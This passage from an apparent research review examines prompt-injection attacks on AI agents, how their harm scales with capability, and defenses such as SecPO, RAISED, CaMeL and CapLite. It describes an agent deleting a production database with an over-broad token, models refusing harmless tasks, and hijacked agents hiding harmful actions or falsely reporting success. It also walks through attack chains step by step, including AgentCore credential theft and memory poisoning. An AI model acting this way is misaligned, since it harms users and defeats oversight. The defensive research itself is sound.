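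In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tested two recent models on AgentDojo in November 2026. Their software, also called AutoPI, uses a language model to write injections and revise the ones that fail. It can work through a catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection, or keep revising AgentDojo's standard attack. They also ran Yin and colleagues' trained attacker. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

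| Attack | Most attempts per case | Qwen3.6-35B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, unchanged | 1 | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| AutoPI, working through the catalogue | 529 | 42.9% | 6.2% |
| AutoPI, revising the standard attack | 601 | 68.2% | 6.2% |
| Yin and colleagues' trained attacker | 41 for Qwen, 100 for Haiku | 84.1% | 5.2% |

The static attack succeeded about two and a half times as often on Qwen as on Haiku. When AutoPI could revise the attack hundreds of times, it succeeded 11 times as often on Qwen, so the static test had greatly understated the difference between the models. In other comparisons, a difference has disappeared when the attacker was stronger, so static tests can also overstate differences.

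Haiku's results are encouraging for a small model, but less certain than Qwen's. The researchers tested it on only 97 cases, compared with almost 950 for Qwen, and six successful attacks are consistent with a true rate of roughly 3% to 13%. AutoPI also used Qwen3.6-35B to write every attack, and Damianakis and Psounis did not try a stronger attacker. Yin and colleagues' attacker had never trained on Haiku, and the result for Muse Spark 1.2 shows how much that training can help. The study left out the strongest models, such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because of cost.

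Even a successful attacker can miss a model's weak point. Damianakis and Psounis found that over 99% of the trained attacker's successful attacks on Qwen claimed some kind of authority, while AutoPI also succeeded with methods the trained attacker hardly used. In a Google DeepMind test they cite, a general adaptive attacker missed how well it could do by planting text that imitates a new turn in the conversation. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood the general attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use that method.

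### Which comparisons survive a change of attacker?

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 show how much a comparison between model generations can depend on the attacker. Anthropic tested both on computer use, with thinking on and no safeguards.

| Attacker | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original version of Shade | 0% | 0% |
| Stronger version, one attempt | 28.0% | 17.8% |
| Stronger version, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 78.6% |

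The original attacker's results showed no clear difference between the two models. The stronger attacker succeeded less often on Opus 4.6 with a single attempt, but with 200 attempts it broke 11 of the 14 scenarios on both models. The newer model therefore took more attempts to break in some scenarios, but it did not hold out against a persistent attacker in any more of them.

A larger difference in coding remained after repeated attempts. Within 200 attempts, Shade succeeded in 70% of scenarios against Sonnet 4.5 and 10% against Opus 4.5, again with thinking and without safeguards. A better attacker might still close that gap. Opus 5's large advantage over Opus 4.8 in coding mostly or entirely disappeared against a later version of Shade.

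The results for OpenAI's models include one apparent improvement between generations. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6 Luna and 47.3% against GPT-6 Luna. But the attacker had trained only on the older of the two models, so the comparison favors GPT-6 Luna. If further training helped the attacker as much as it did against Muse Spark 1.2, most of the difference would disappear.

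The comparison between GPT-5.6 Luna and the larger, stronger GPT-5.6 Terra is fairer, because the attacker trained on both. Terra was harder to hijack on the external benchmark and remained so against the trained attacker, whose success rate within ten attempts was 45.0% against Terra and 93.8% against Luna. Both models belong to the same generation, so this single comparison isn't evidence of progress over time.

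## Does hijacking a more capable agent do more harm?

A hijacked agent can do more harm if it is more skilled, has more access or runs longer without supervision. Research and accidents have shown how each can matter. But attack success rates don't measure *H*, the harm of a completed goal, because they count an email wrongly marked as read and a stolen password as one success each.

### Skill and permission

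The harm a hijacked agent does depends on both its skill and its permissions. Its skill is what it can do, such as plan many steps, find login details or write working code. Its permissions are the accounts, tools and data that people let it use, and how long it may run before anyone checks its work. A developer can improve an agent's skill without changing its permissions.

| | Narrow permissions | Broad permissions |
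|---|---|---|
| Less skilled agent | Leaks or damages the little it can reach | Does serious damage if a simple command is enough |
| More skilled agent | Picks out the most valuable thing it can reach, and may find a way to reach more | Can carry out a long attack across several systems |

An agent needs almost no skill to carry out some very harmful goals. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that fix faults in cloud software by reading logs, which are records that programs write as they run, and then executing commands. Shah planted instructions in the logs and tried 32 attacks five times each on eight models. In the condition where the agents were supposed to act, Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command word for word in 86.2% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

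On six of the eight models, at least one attack made the agent download and run a program. The attacker then has their own program on the machine and no longer needs the agent, so the harm depends on what that machine can access. Llama 3.3 is far from the most capable model in use, but hijacking it this way could do as much harm as hijacking a much more capable one.

An agent's skill matters more when it has to find something, such as an access token, before it can do harm. *System prompts are not security controls in AI agent governance*, an analysis by NHI Mgmt Group, describes how a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds. While trying to fix a problem, the agent had found and used an access token with far more permissions than the job required. No attacker was involved, but an attacker could make a hijacked agent take the same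 steps. A less skilled agent might not have found the token or worked out how to use it. A token with narrower permissions would not have let any agent delete the database.

The case also shows how an agent's skill can expand its access. Nobody had meant to let the agent delete the database. It could do so only because it found the token, so a more skilled agent may in practice have more access than its user realizes.

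### Why better agents may get more access

Smith (2026) argues in *A Package Name Was All It Took* that any agent that does real work needs real access, for example to write code, query data or call cloud services. An agent needs a database's password to repair it, but not to give advice about it.

Users also have a reason to supervise a better agent less. Suppose that checking an action takes 10 cents' worth of the user's time and a mistake costs $20. If the agent makes a mistake in 5% of its actions, a check prevents $1 of damage on average and is worth making. If a newer agent makes a mistake in 0.2% of its actions, a check prevents only 4 cents of damage on average, and a sensible user stops checking. But those checks might also have caught a hijacking. Users see their agent's ordinary mistakes all the time and may never have seen an attack, so they will probably decide whether to check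 based on the mistakes.

This argument is plausible, but testing it requires data on what people actually do. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of organizations were experimenting with AI agents. The survey is evidence of wide use, which affects *N*, the number of injections that agents encounter, but it doesn't measure whether people give a better model more access than they gave the previous one. A direct test would compare the same users' permissions and approval settings before and after they switched models.

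### Longer goals

An attacker can change goals as agents improve. As before, the chance of completing a goal of *k* steps is *qᵏ*, where *q* is the chance of getting each step right. Suppose an attacker can choose between a two-step goal that does $500 of harm and a ten-step goal that does $2,000. The table shows the average harm if the agent follows the injection.

| Chance of getting a step right | Two-step goal | Ten-step goal | Better choice for the attacker |
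|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $320 | $215 | Two steps |
| 98% | $480 | $1,634 | Ten steps |

If the attacker kept the short goal, the agent's improvement in skill would raise the average harm by half. Because the attacker can switch to the long goal, the average harm rises about fivefold, from $320 to $1,634. A benchmark with fixed goals can't measure the extra harm that comes from switching.

Hijacking a more skilled agent could also let an attacker pursue much more harmful goals. If a model could break into a company's network and take it over without help, an attacker who hijacked an agent built on that model could target the whole network instead of a single file.

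A test that assigned the model this break-in as its task would measure the skill, but not *f*, the chance that an agent follows a planted instruction. An agent in ordinary use might well refuse a request to attack its employer's network.

If the agent went along with such a request, the attacker could use its skill. A criminal who can get a strong model to hack directly already has that skill. But hijacking a company's agent may also give the criminal inside access, because the agent may already be logged in to systems that an outsider would first have to break into.

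Each extra step in an attacker's goal gives the agent another chance to recognize the attack. In ANGLER, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked on most of the planted pop-ups, but only a small share of those attacks succeeded, possibly because it noticed something wrong after the first click. A capable agent might also refuse an openly destructive goal that a weaker one wouldn't understand. So an agent won't necessarily follow the most harmful goal it could complete.

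### Hiding the harm from the user

A user who learns of a hijacking can change a password, cancel a payment or disconnect the agent. If the agent's reply looks normal, the attacker has more time before the user responds. Gray Swan's Arena, a contest to hijack agents with planted text, is the largest test of how often hijacked agents give normal-looking replies.

In most of its scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and then a language model scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria. The attack passed only if the reply scored highly enough on every criterion. The reply always had to conceal the injection and the harmful action. In some scenarios it also had to mislead the user, for instance by presenting a destructive command as routine maintenance. In another, the user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review,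 and the attacker had to make it post a one-star review and report that the five-star review had gone up.

Dziemian and colleagues give a "tool & prompt judge pass rate" of 24% to 46% for the more robust models. This seems to be a share of the attempts in which the agent took the harmful action. It can't be a share of all attempts, because overall success rates in the contest were between 0.5% and 8.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the harmful action occurred in about 16% of attempts and the joint pass rate was about 53%. Multiplying the two gives the model's overall success rate of 8.5%. The first column of figures for the Claude models below comes from the same calculation in reverse.

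| Model | Harmful action, share of attempts | Reply also passed, share of harmful actions | Both, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 16% | about 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3.1% | 41.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2.7% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2.1% | 23.7% | 0.5% |

Concealment had no consistent relationship with capability in the contest. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones took the harmful action less often and hid it less often when they did. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier, but its replies hid the harmful action slightly more often (37.8% compared with 33.2%).

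The effect on *H* could still be large. Suppose an attack does $200 of harm if the user notices it at once and $2,000 if it stays hidden. If the shares in the table are the chances that it stays hidden, the average harm would be about $950 for Haiku 4.5 and $630 for Opus 4.5. With these invented figures, the stronger model does a third less harm per hijacking, only because it reveals the attack more often.

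These shares may differ in real attacks. The participants were trying to make the agent hide what it did, and they could see its reply before they submitted an attack for judging, which criminals usually can't do. A reply could also fail without clearly warning the user, if it didn't mislead them in exactly the required way. A warning also helps only if somebody reads it. Many agents keep a full record of their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

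An agent can also hide an attack just by doing its job well. If the task is finished and the result looks right, the user has little reason to look further. A 2026 study of attacks that pass through saved files measured how often this happens.

### Harm that lasts beyond one session

*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions and code that a user installs for a particular job. Each test had two sessions. In the first, the agent did a task and saved a file. In the second, it used the file for a related task, without access to the first conversation.

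One test begins with a request to summarize customer support records. A malicious skill makes the agent add a note to the summary that a copy should also go to another address. In the next session, the user asks the agent to send the summary to the company's support portal. A second malicious skill tells the agent to carry out any pending actions in the file, so it sends the summary to both the portal and the attacker. Nothing harmful leaves the company in the first session, and in the second the agent no longer has the conversation that would explain where the note came from.

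Liao and colleagues wrote 270 such tests in ten areas of business and ran them on seven models, for 1,890 runs in all. Their attack success rate is the share of runs in which the harm occurred. The stricter chain rate counts only runs in which the harm came about through the saved file, as planned.

| Model | User's tasks completed | Attack succeeded | Full chain succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 85.6% | 77.4% | 61.1% |
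| GPT-5.4 | 88.9% | 70.4% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.6% | 68.1% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.9% | 75.9% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.3% | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.4% | 46.7% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.4% | 55.2% | 42.6% |

Models that completed more of the users' tasks also tended to complete more of the attack chains. The correlation is about 0.80, or 0.63 without Haiku 4.5, but it is very uncertain because there are only seven models. Part of it also arises because an agent that breaks down halfway completes neither the user's task nor the attack.

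Within each company's range, the larger model completed more attack chains than the smaller one. For example, GPT-5.4 completed more than GPT-5.4-mini. But Gemini 3.7 Flash completed fewer than Gemini 3.6 Flash, although it did better at the users' tasks. So competence seems to help these long attacks succeed, but a newer generation can still resist them better.

In 1,001 runs, or 53.0%, the agent completed both the user's tasks and the attack. Agents finished the user's tasks in 82% of the runs where the attack succeeded, but in only 66% of the runs where it failed. A user who checked only that the work had been done would therefore miss most of the successful attacks.

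Attacks that saved a false fact completed the full chain most often, in 61.0% of runs, compared with 49.5% for attacks that saved an instruction. In one case, a malicious skill makes the agent record a software fault as fixed when there is only a workaround. In a later session, the agent uses that record to write a guide telling customers that the fault is fixed. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside text might be no safer against these attacks, because the saved record contains no instruction to ignore.

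The attacker in this study had a big advantage over someone who plants text on a web page, because the user had installed both malicious skills and agents are supposed to follow the skills they are given. The agents also ran without anyone approving their tool calls. The high success rates are therefore little evidence of how well ordinary injections work, but the study does show that ending a conversation doesn't remove what a hijacked agent has saved.

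Many agents keep a memory between conversations, which an attacker can use in the same way. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported on four attacks that different research teams published within ten days in July, including one through a poisoned memory. The security company Zenity demonstrated another with a malicious tool server, a program that offers tools to agents over a network. An update to the server poisoned the memory of a company's sales agent. After that, each new sales lead went to the attacker, and the agent encrypted the company's own copy.

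When the harm repeats, *H* depends on how long it takes someone to notice. If each use of the poisoned memory costs *h*, and each use has a chance *v* of being noticed, then on average

*H* = *h* ÷ *v*

If each use of a hijacked agent costs $50 and has a 10% chance of being detected, the expected total harm is $500. If the chance of detection falls to 5%, the expected total rises to $1,000. Anything that makes the agent's work look more normal therefore increases the expected total harm, even if each use does no more damage than before.

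### Spread from one agent to others

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. One, the orchestrator, hands out tasks and combines results. A hijacked agent can pass the attacker's instructions to other agents that never read the text they came from.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested this on a system of six agents that analyzed companies' financial filings. They describe a case in which the compliance agent reads a planted instruction to approve every request. It sends its approval to the orchestrator, which trusts the compliance agent and passes the approval on without checking it again.

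The system's prompts told the agents to reject unauthorized requests. Paul and Nandy tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each and counted a success when an agent acted outside its permitted role.

| Route of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| User's input | 19% |
| Tool results, such as documents | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 31% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator's coordination | 28% |

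The attacks through messages seem to start from an agent that is already hijacked, so an outsider would first have to hijack that agent, for example through a document. If the two steps are independent, the chance of reaching a second agent this way is 43% × 31%, or about 13%.

Whether an attack keeps spreading depends on how many other agents each hijacked agent can reach. If a hijacked agent sends the instruction to five others and each follows it 31% of the time, it hijacks about 1.6 more on average. As with a disease, the attack can grow if that average is above one, which at 31% means each hijacked agent must reach at least four others. This is only a rough guide, because Paul and Nandy did not test repeated spread, and a message that works on one agent may not work on the next.

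Their figures probably overstate the usual risk. They ran each attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B but published only the highest of the three rates, so the results also can't show whether attacks spread more easily among stronger models. Paul and Nandy say that attacks on the orchestrator have the highest impact because they can turn one hijacked agent into a failure of the whole system, but they didn't measure the damage.

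An attack can also spread through shared permissions, without any agent persuading another. On October 8, 2026, Zenity's research team published an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which companies run their AI agents. Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, explains how it worked:

1. The researchers built a simple agent with a tool for making web requests. In the chat, they asked it to fetch its own temporary login details from an internal service and send them to a server they controlled. It did.
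2. The login details also worked outside Amazon's platform, so the researchers could use them from their own computer.
3. By default, the role attached to the agent covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, not just that one. The researchers could download the other agents' source code, read users' private conversations, call internal agents and collect stored passwords for other services.
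4. They could also write to the other agents' long-term memory. They added entries that told an agent to fetch a page they controlled before every answer and follow the instructions on it.

The stolen login details expire within hours, but the poisoned memory remains, and employees would keep talking to what looked like their company's usual assistant.

The researchers used direct injection, typing their request into the chat. A planted document might deliver a similar request to an agent with the same tool, but they didn't test that. The agent needed hardly any skill, since it only fetched some text and sent it on. The default permissions allowed the hijacking of one agent to compromise all of them. If the agent's role had been limited to its own work, hijacking it would have exposed little else.

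Zenity told Amazon in December 2025 that the login details could be accessed, and reported the broad role in January 2026. Amazon made the first step harder in February. Sometime between late June and late September, it cut back the default role, which can no longer call other agents or read their private conversations. Amazon disputes that this was a vulnerability and calls the behavior "expected and documented". The case is still the clearest example of how *H* can rise or fall without any change in the model.

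### Injections and losses outside the laboratory

This harm is more than hypothetical because agents meet injections in real use. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* collected instructions planted in real web pages, and Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at AI assistants as well as people.

Closed commercial models followed the web instructions in only 0.6% of test runs, but even a low rate can matter because, as Dziemian and colleagues point out, an agent may process thousands of outside texts a day. If a company's agents read 5,000 texts a day and one in 10,000 contained an injection, they would meet about 180 injections a year and, at a rate of 0.6%, follow about one.

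The financial cost of such attacks is much harder to establish. Researchers staged the attacks on AgentCore and the sales agent, and the deleted PocketOS database was a real loss but an accident. In none of these cases did a criminal cause a documented loss by planting text for an agent. The cases show what a hijacking could do, but not how much harm a typical one does.

A lack of reported losses would not prove that the harm is small. The victim of a well-hidden attack may not know about it, and a company that discovers its login details were stolen may never learn that an agent leaked them. But counting every planted instruction as a loss would overstate the harm, because most of those on the web probably never reach an agent that would follow them and has the tools to do damage.

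### How expected harm can rise while attacks succeed less often

The formula for expected harm gives the increase in *H* that would cancel out an improvement in security. The following numbers are invented.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the injection (*f*) | 20% | 4% |
| Completes the goal once it has followed (*c*) | 30% | 90% |
| Attack success rate (*f* × *c*) | 6% | 3.6% |
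| Harm of a completed goal (*H*) | $500 | $2,000 |
| Expected harm per injection (*f* × *c* × *H*) | $30 | $72 |

The newer agent follows a fifth as many injections, and its attack success rate is 40% lower. But each injection it encounters does more than twice as much harm on average.

Write 1 for the older agent and 2 for the newer one. The newer agent does less harm per injection only if

*f*₂ × *c*₂ × *H*₂ < *f*₁ × *c*₁ × *H*₁

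Dividing both sides by *f*₂ × *c*₂ × *H*₁ gives

*H*₂ ÷ *H*₁ < (*f*₁ × *c*₁) ÷ (*f*₂ × *c*₂)

The right-hand side is the older agent's attack success rate divided by the newer one's, and the break-even point is where the two sides are equal. In the example, the success rate fell by a factor of 6 ÷ 3.6, or about 1.7, while the harm of a completed goal grew by a factor of 4. To break even, that harm could be at most $833. If it stayed at $2,000, the newer agent would have to follow no more than about 1.7% of injections instead of 4%.

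This comparison is for a single injection. If people also give the newer agent more to read, total harm grows with *N*. An agent that encounters twice as many injections needs half the attack success rate to keep total harm the same.

In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 3.7% on Opus 5. By the same calculation, Opus 5 would be more dangerous under those attacks only if a successful hijacking did more than 8.5 times as much harm as one of Opus 4.8. In coding, the stronger version of Gray Swan's attacking software succeeded roughly 89% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 79% on Opus 5, so a rise of only about 13% in the harm per successful attack would cancel the improvement.

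No benchmark appears to have measured *H* across model generations, so we don't know whether it has risen by 13% or by a factor of 8.5. AgentDojo, INFUSE and the Arena record whether an attacker reached a set goal. Liao and colleagues sort the results by type of harm but don't measure how large the harm is.

A benchmark for the damage done by hijacked agents would have to let attackers choose their goals, because a fixed goal hides the extra damage a more skilled agent could do. It would also need a consistent way to value the damage, including damage from attacks that fail halfway. Running the old and new models with identical permissions would show how much of any increase in damage comes from skill. Each model could then be run with the permissions its users typically grant, which would also include the effect of users' trust.

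## Can safeguards keep the harm from growing with capability?

Safeguards can offset much of the extra danger of a more capable agent, but none protects against every attack, and the strictest ones prevent the agent from doing some of its work. The table shows which factor in the expected-harm formula each kind of safeguard mainly lowers and how well it works as models improve.

| Safeguard | Mainly lowers | As models improve |
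|---|---|---|
| Training against injection | *f*, the chance of following | Seems to work at least as well |
| A plan that outside text can't change | *f* | Stays secure, and the strongest models lose less utility |
| Limits on permissions | *H*, the harm of a completed goal | Hold if software enforces them, but people may loosen them |
| User approval | *c*, the chance of completion | Probably weakens, because people check a reliable agent less |

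### Training a model to put the user first

The simplest protection is a warning in the prompt, which cut attack success from 58.2% to 14.3% in one of INFUSE's tests. Training builds a similar rule into the model itself. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, describe how this works for Meta SecAlign:

1. The developer gives outside text its own message type, so the model can tell it from the user's request.
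2. Software takes an ordinary example, such as a question about a document, and adds an unrelated instruction to the document.
3. The original model writes two answers. For the preferred answer, it sees the question and the clean document. For the rejected answer, it sees only the added instruction and any text that goes with it.
4. Training makes the preferred answer more likely, and the rejected one less likely, when the model reads the altered document.

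Meta SecAlign resists fixed attacks well but fails against adaptive ones. Chen and colleagues give two reasons. It practiced only on weak, fixed injections, and its training formula set a low standard. Write *x* for the clean input, *x′* for the input with the injection, *y*₊ for the preferred answer and *y*₋ for the rejected one. If π is the model in training and π₀ the original, training tries to increase

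*m* = ln[π(*y*₊ | *x′*) / π(*y*₋ | *x′*)] − ln[π₀(*y*₊ | *x′*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x′*)]

The first term measures how strongly the new model prefers the right answer under attack, and the second measures the same preference in the original model. But the original is easy to hijack, so the new model can score higher than the original without becoming secure. SecPO replaces *x′* with *x* in the second term, so the new model under attack is compared with the original model when there is no attack.

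Suppose the original model is 10 times as likely to give the attacker's answer as the right one under attack, and 1,000 times as likely to give the right answer without an attack. A partly trained model that is equally likely to give either answer has an *m* of 2.3 under the old formula, so it already seems to be doing well. Under SecPO its *m* is −6.9, so training pushes it much harder.

Chen and colleagues also made the practice attacks stronger. For each example, another model made 240 attempts to find the injection that worked best on the model in training. The team ran this search on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then reused the attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows attack success rates for the Qwen model. The team tested 1,838 cases from DTaP-Bench, a set of difficult cases with strong, fixed attacks.

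| Test | No added training | Meta SecAlign's method | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| AgentDyn, fixed attacks | 22.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| DTaP-Bench, fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

Meta SecAlign's method seemed to remove more than nine-tenths of the risk from a fixed attack, but it removed almost none of the risk from a persistent attacker. SecPO's 8.8% attack success rate is a real improvement, though it comes from only 7 successes in 80 cases, which is consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 17%. The model still completed 90.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 89.7% before.

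On DTaP-Bench, 140 attacks still succeeded against the SecPO model, and in 75 of them the model also completed the user's task. Many of these attacks presented the attacker's step as a necessary part of the job. In one, a project's documentation falsely claimed that the tests would pass only if the agent added insecure code. The agent fixed the user's problem and added the code. So training can make hijackings much rarer without making the remaining ones easier to notice.

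Larger models seem to benefit from training at least as much as smaller ones. In INFUSE, Meta SecAlign's training helped the larger Llama model more. With SecPO, an attacker trained separately on each model succeeded in 7.0% of cases against the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 1.8% against the 27-billion-parameter Qwen. A different attack that searched for working injections succeeded about equally often against both (12.3% and 13.3%). Qwen was trained only on attacks made for Llama, so this comparison may understate how much training could help it.

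### Keeping the instructions that an agent needs

A model that learns to ignore outside instructions may ignore helpful ones too. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs a verification code to change a user's password. The original model looked up the code with its tools and finished the job. After training against prompt injection, the model stopped and asked the user for the code, although its instructions were to finish without help.

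To prevent this, RAISED has the model write its own practice tasks, many of which require acting on guidance in a tool result. The model solves them and then writes injections for the same tool results. A copy of the model reads the tool results with the injections and learns to predict the same next words as the original, which reads them without the injections. Since the helpful guidance appears in both versions, the copy can learn to ignore the injections without ignoring the guidance.

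Dhouib and colleagues compared RAISED with SecAlign++, the training method behind Meta SecAlign, on Gemma-4-12B.

| Training | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: utility | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39.5% | 84.5% | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 1.0% | 45.6% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 60.0% |

The two methods gave about the same security, but RAISED kept nearly all the utility. The utility gap was widest on AgentDyn, where agents need instructions from third parties. The rate at which a model begins the attacker's tool call is close to *f*. In 72 AgentDojo cases, that rate was 62.5% for the original model and 12.5% for the RAISED model. All of these attacks were static, so RAISED has not been tested against the kind of attacker that broke Meta SecAlign.

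RAISED also helped Qwen3.8-27B, a stronger model that was already hard to hijack. The model's attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 5.8% to 0.9%, and its utility fell by 1.4 percentage points. SecAlign++ did not reduce its utility on either benchmark. Nemotron, the weakest of the three models tested, also lost little utility from training, so Qwen's small losses may not be due to its greater capability.

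Training can also make models less likely to follow the user's instructions in longer conversations. In *Heads of Security*, a model trained with SecAlign followed them only 43% of the time when outside text first appeared in the second turn, while the original model did so at least 97% of the time. Caution may lead even leading models to complete fewer tasks. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and they attribute much of the shortfall to Opus 5 refusing harmless tasks.

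### Plans that outside text can't change

Training makes a model less likely to obey an attacker. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and others, instead keeps the attacker's text away from the model that chooses the actions. Suppose the user in the inbox example also wants the agent to send the summary to a colleague, Dana.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, has another model summarize them and sends the result to Dana.
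2. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the emails as data, and the planner never sees them.
3. A second model reads the emails and writes the summary. It has no tools. If an email asks for a contract, this model may want to obey, but all it can do is write a bad summary.
4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before every tool call, it checks rules on where data may go, for example that private mail may go only to people with permission to read it. It blocks any call that breaks a rule.

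Even if the second model obeyed every injection it read, the agent wouldn't search for the contract, because the program contains no such step. For attacks that need a new action, *f* is therefore zero no matter how robust or capable the model is.

The protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in a team its own CaMeL, which cut attack success on GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%. The remaining attacks worked because one agent put text from an outside source into its request to another, whose planner then treated it as a trusted instruction. When the researchers made agents pass outside data through a separate channel, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded.

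CaMeL also relies on the model to write a working program, which small models often can't do. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) presents a stricter system for small models. A planner that sees only the user's request chooses every action that changes something, such as a payment, and leaves blanks for details it doesn't know. The agent then looks things up with read-only tools. Before each payment or message goes out, ordinary code checks that the recipient, the amount and similar details appear in the user's request. If the user asked to pay $40 to Ana, an injection can't change the amount or the payee.

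The AgentDojo tests of CapLite used 15 models. Thirteen have at most 12 billion parameters, and the other two have 32 billion and 35 billion. The table shows averages over all 15.

| Design | Successful attacks, of 13,935 | Utility under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 2,322 | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 29.0% | 17,100 |

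Progent has the agent's own model write rules about which tool calls to allow, and this protection did not improve with model size in the Qwen3 family. With Progent, attack success rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the largest. Without Progent, it rose from about 7% to 30%, so the rules stopped roughly half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on each model.

CapLite improves security but makes the agent much less useful, with utility under attack 21 percentage points lower than with no defense. In 43% of the ordinary tasks that failed, the planner chose the wrong actions or left one out. CapLite's fixed plans also can't repeat a step for each item on a list or choose a step based on what the agent finds.

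### Do stronger models make fixed plans cheaper?

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, CaMeL agents failed most of their failed tasks because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a tool result shows that one is needed, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps its planner anticipated. This helps explain why CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks.

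A better planner should foresee more of these steps and write fewer broken programs. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 tasks about industrial equipment and on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, adapted for teams of agents. The table shows utility without attacks. "Isolated" means the version of CaMeL with the separate data channel.

| Model | Industrial, no defense | Industrial, isolated | AgentDojo, no defense | AgentDojo, isolated |
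|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 kept at least three-quarters of their utility on both benchmarks, while the other models kept between 26% and 67%. This supports the claim, but the trend isn't steady. GPT-4.1 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defense but kept a smaller share of its utility with one. Fable 5's AgentDojo scores are also low because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45 tasks, its utility fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. None of these tests included CaMeL's rules on where data may go, which could also block some legitimate actions.

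Among Xu and colleagues' mostly small models, greater capability did not reduce the loss of utility from CaMeL. Qwen3.5-9B's utility without attacks dropped from 93.8% to 32.0% with CaMeL, while the much weaker Qwen3-4B's dropped from 33.0% to 19.6%. Across the 15 models, the share of utility that CaMeL preserved had a correlation of about −0.5 with utility without the defense. A small model can evidently be good at calling tools one at a time and still be poor at writing a whole program in advance.

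The trend in extra computation is a little more encouraging. CaMeL used about six times as many tokens as the undefended agent on the smallest of these models, but less than twice as many on the largest. On GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens for a typical AgentDojo task.

The performance lost to a fixed plan is the difference between what the model could do freely and what it can do with the plan. Progress raises both, so the loss shrinks only if planning improves faster than the ability to react. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) found that a fixed plan can help less when the model following it is more capable. It used GPT-5 to plan for smaller models that operate a computer through its screen. The fixed plan raised the share of completed tasks by 8.6 percentage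 points with a 7-billion-parameter screen model, but by only 2.5 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The paper suggests that a better screen model could have found approaches that the plan ruled out.

Some designs give up less flexibility. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* lets the agent see a web page and plan as it goes, but hides the parts that strangers wrote. The agent can ask a separate model about a hidden part, but receives only a limited type of answer, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. None of the paper's strengthened WASP attacks succeeded. On ten custom websites, three leading models kept their utility, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the usual cost. With this protection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was cheaper to run than Sonnet 4.5, though its cost rose by a larger proportion. The guarantee holds only if someone has correctly labeled which parts of each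 page to hide.

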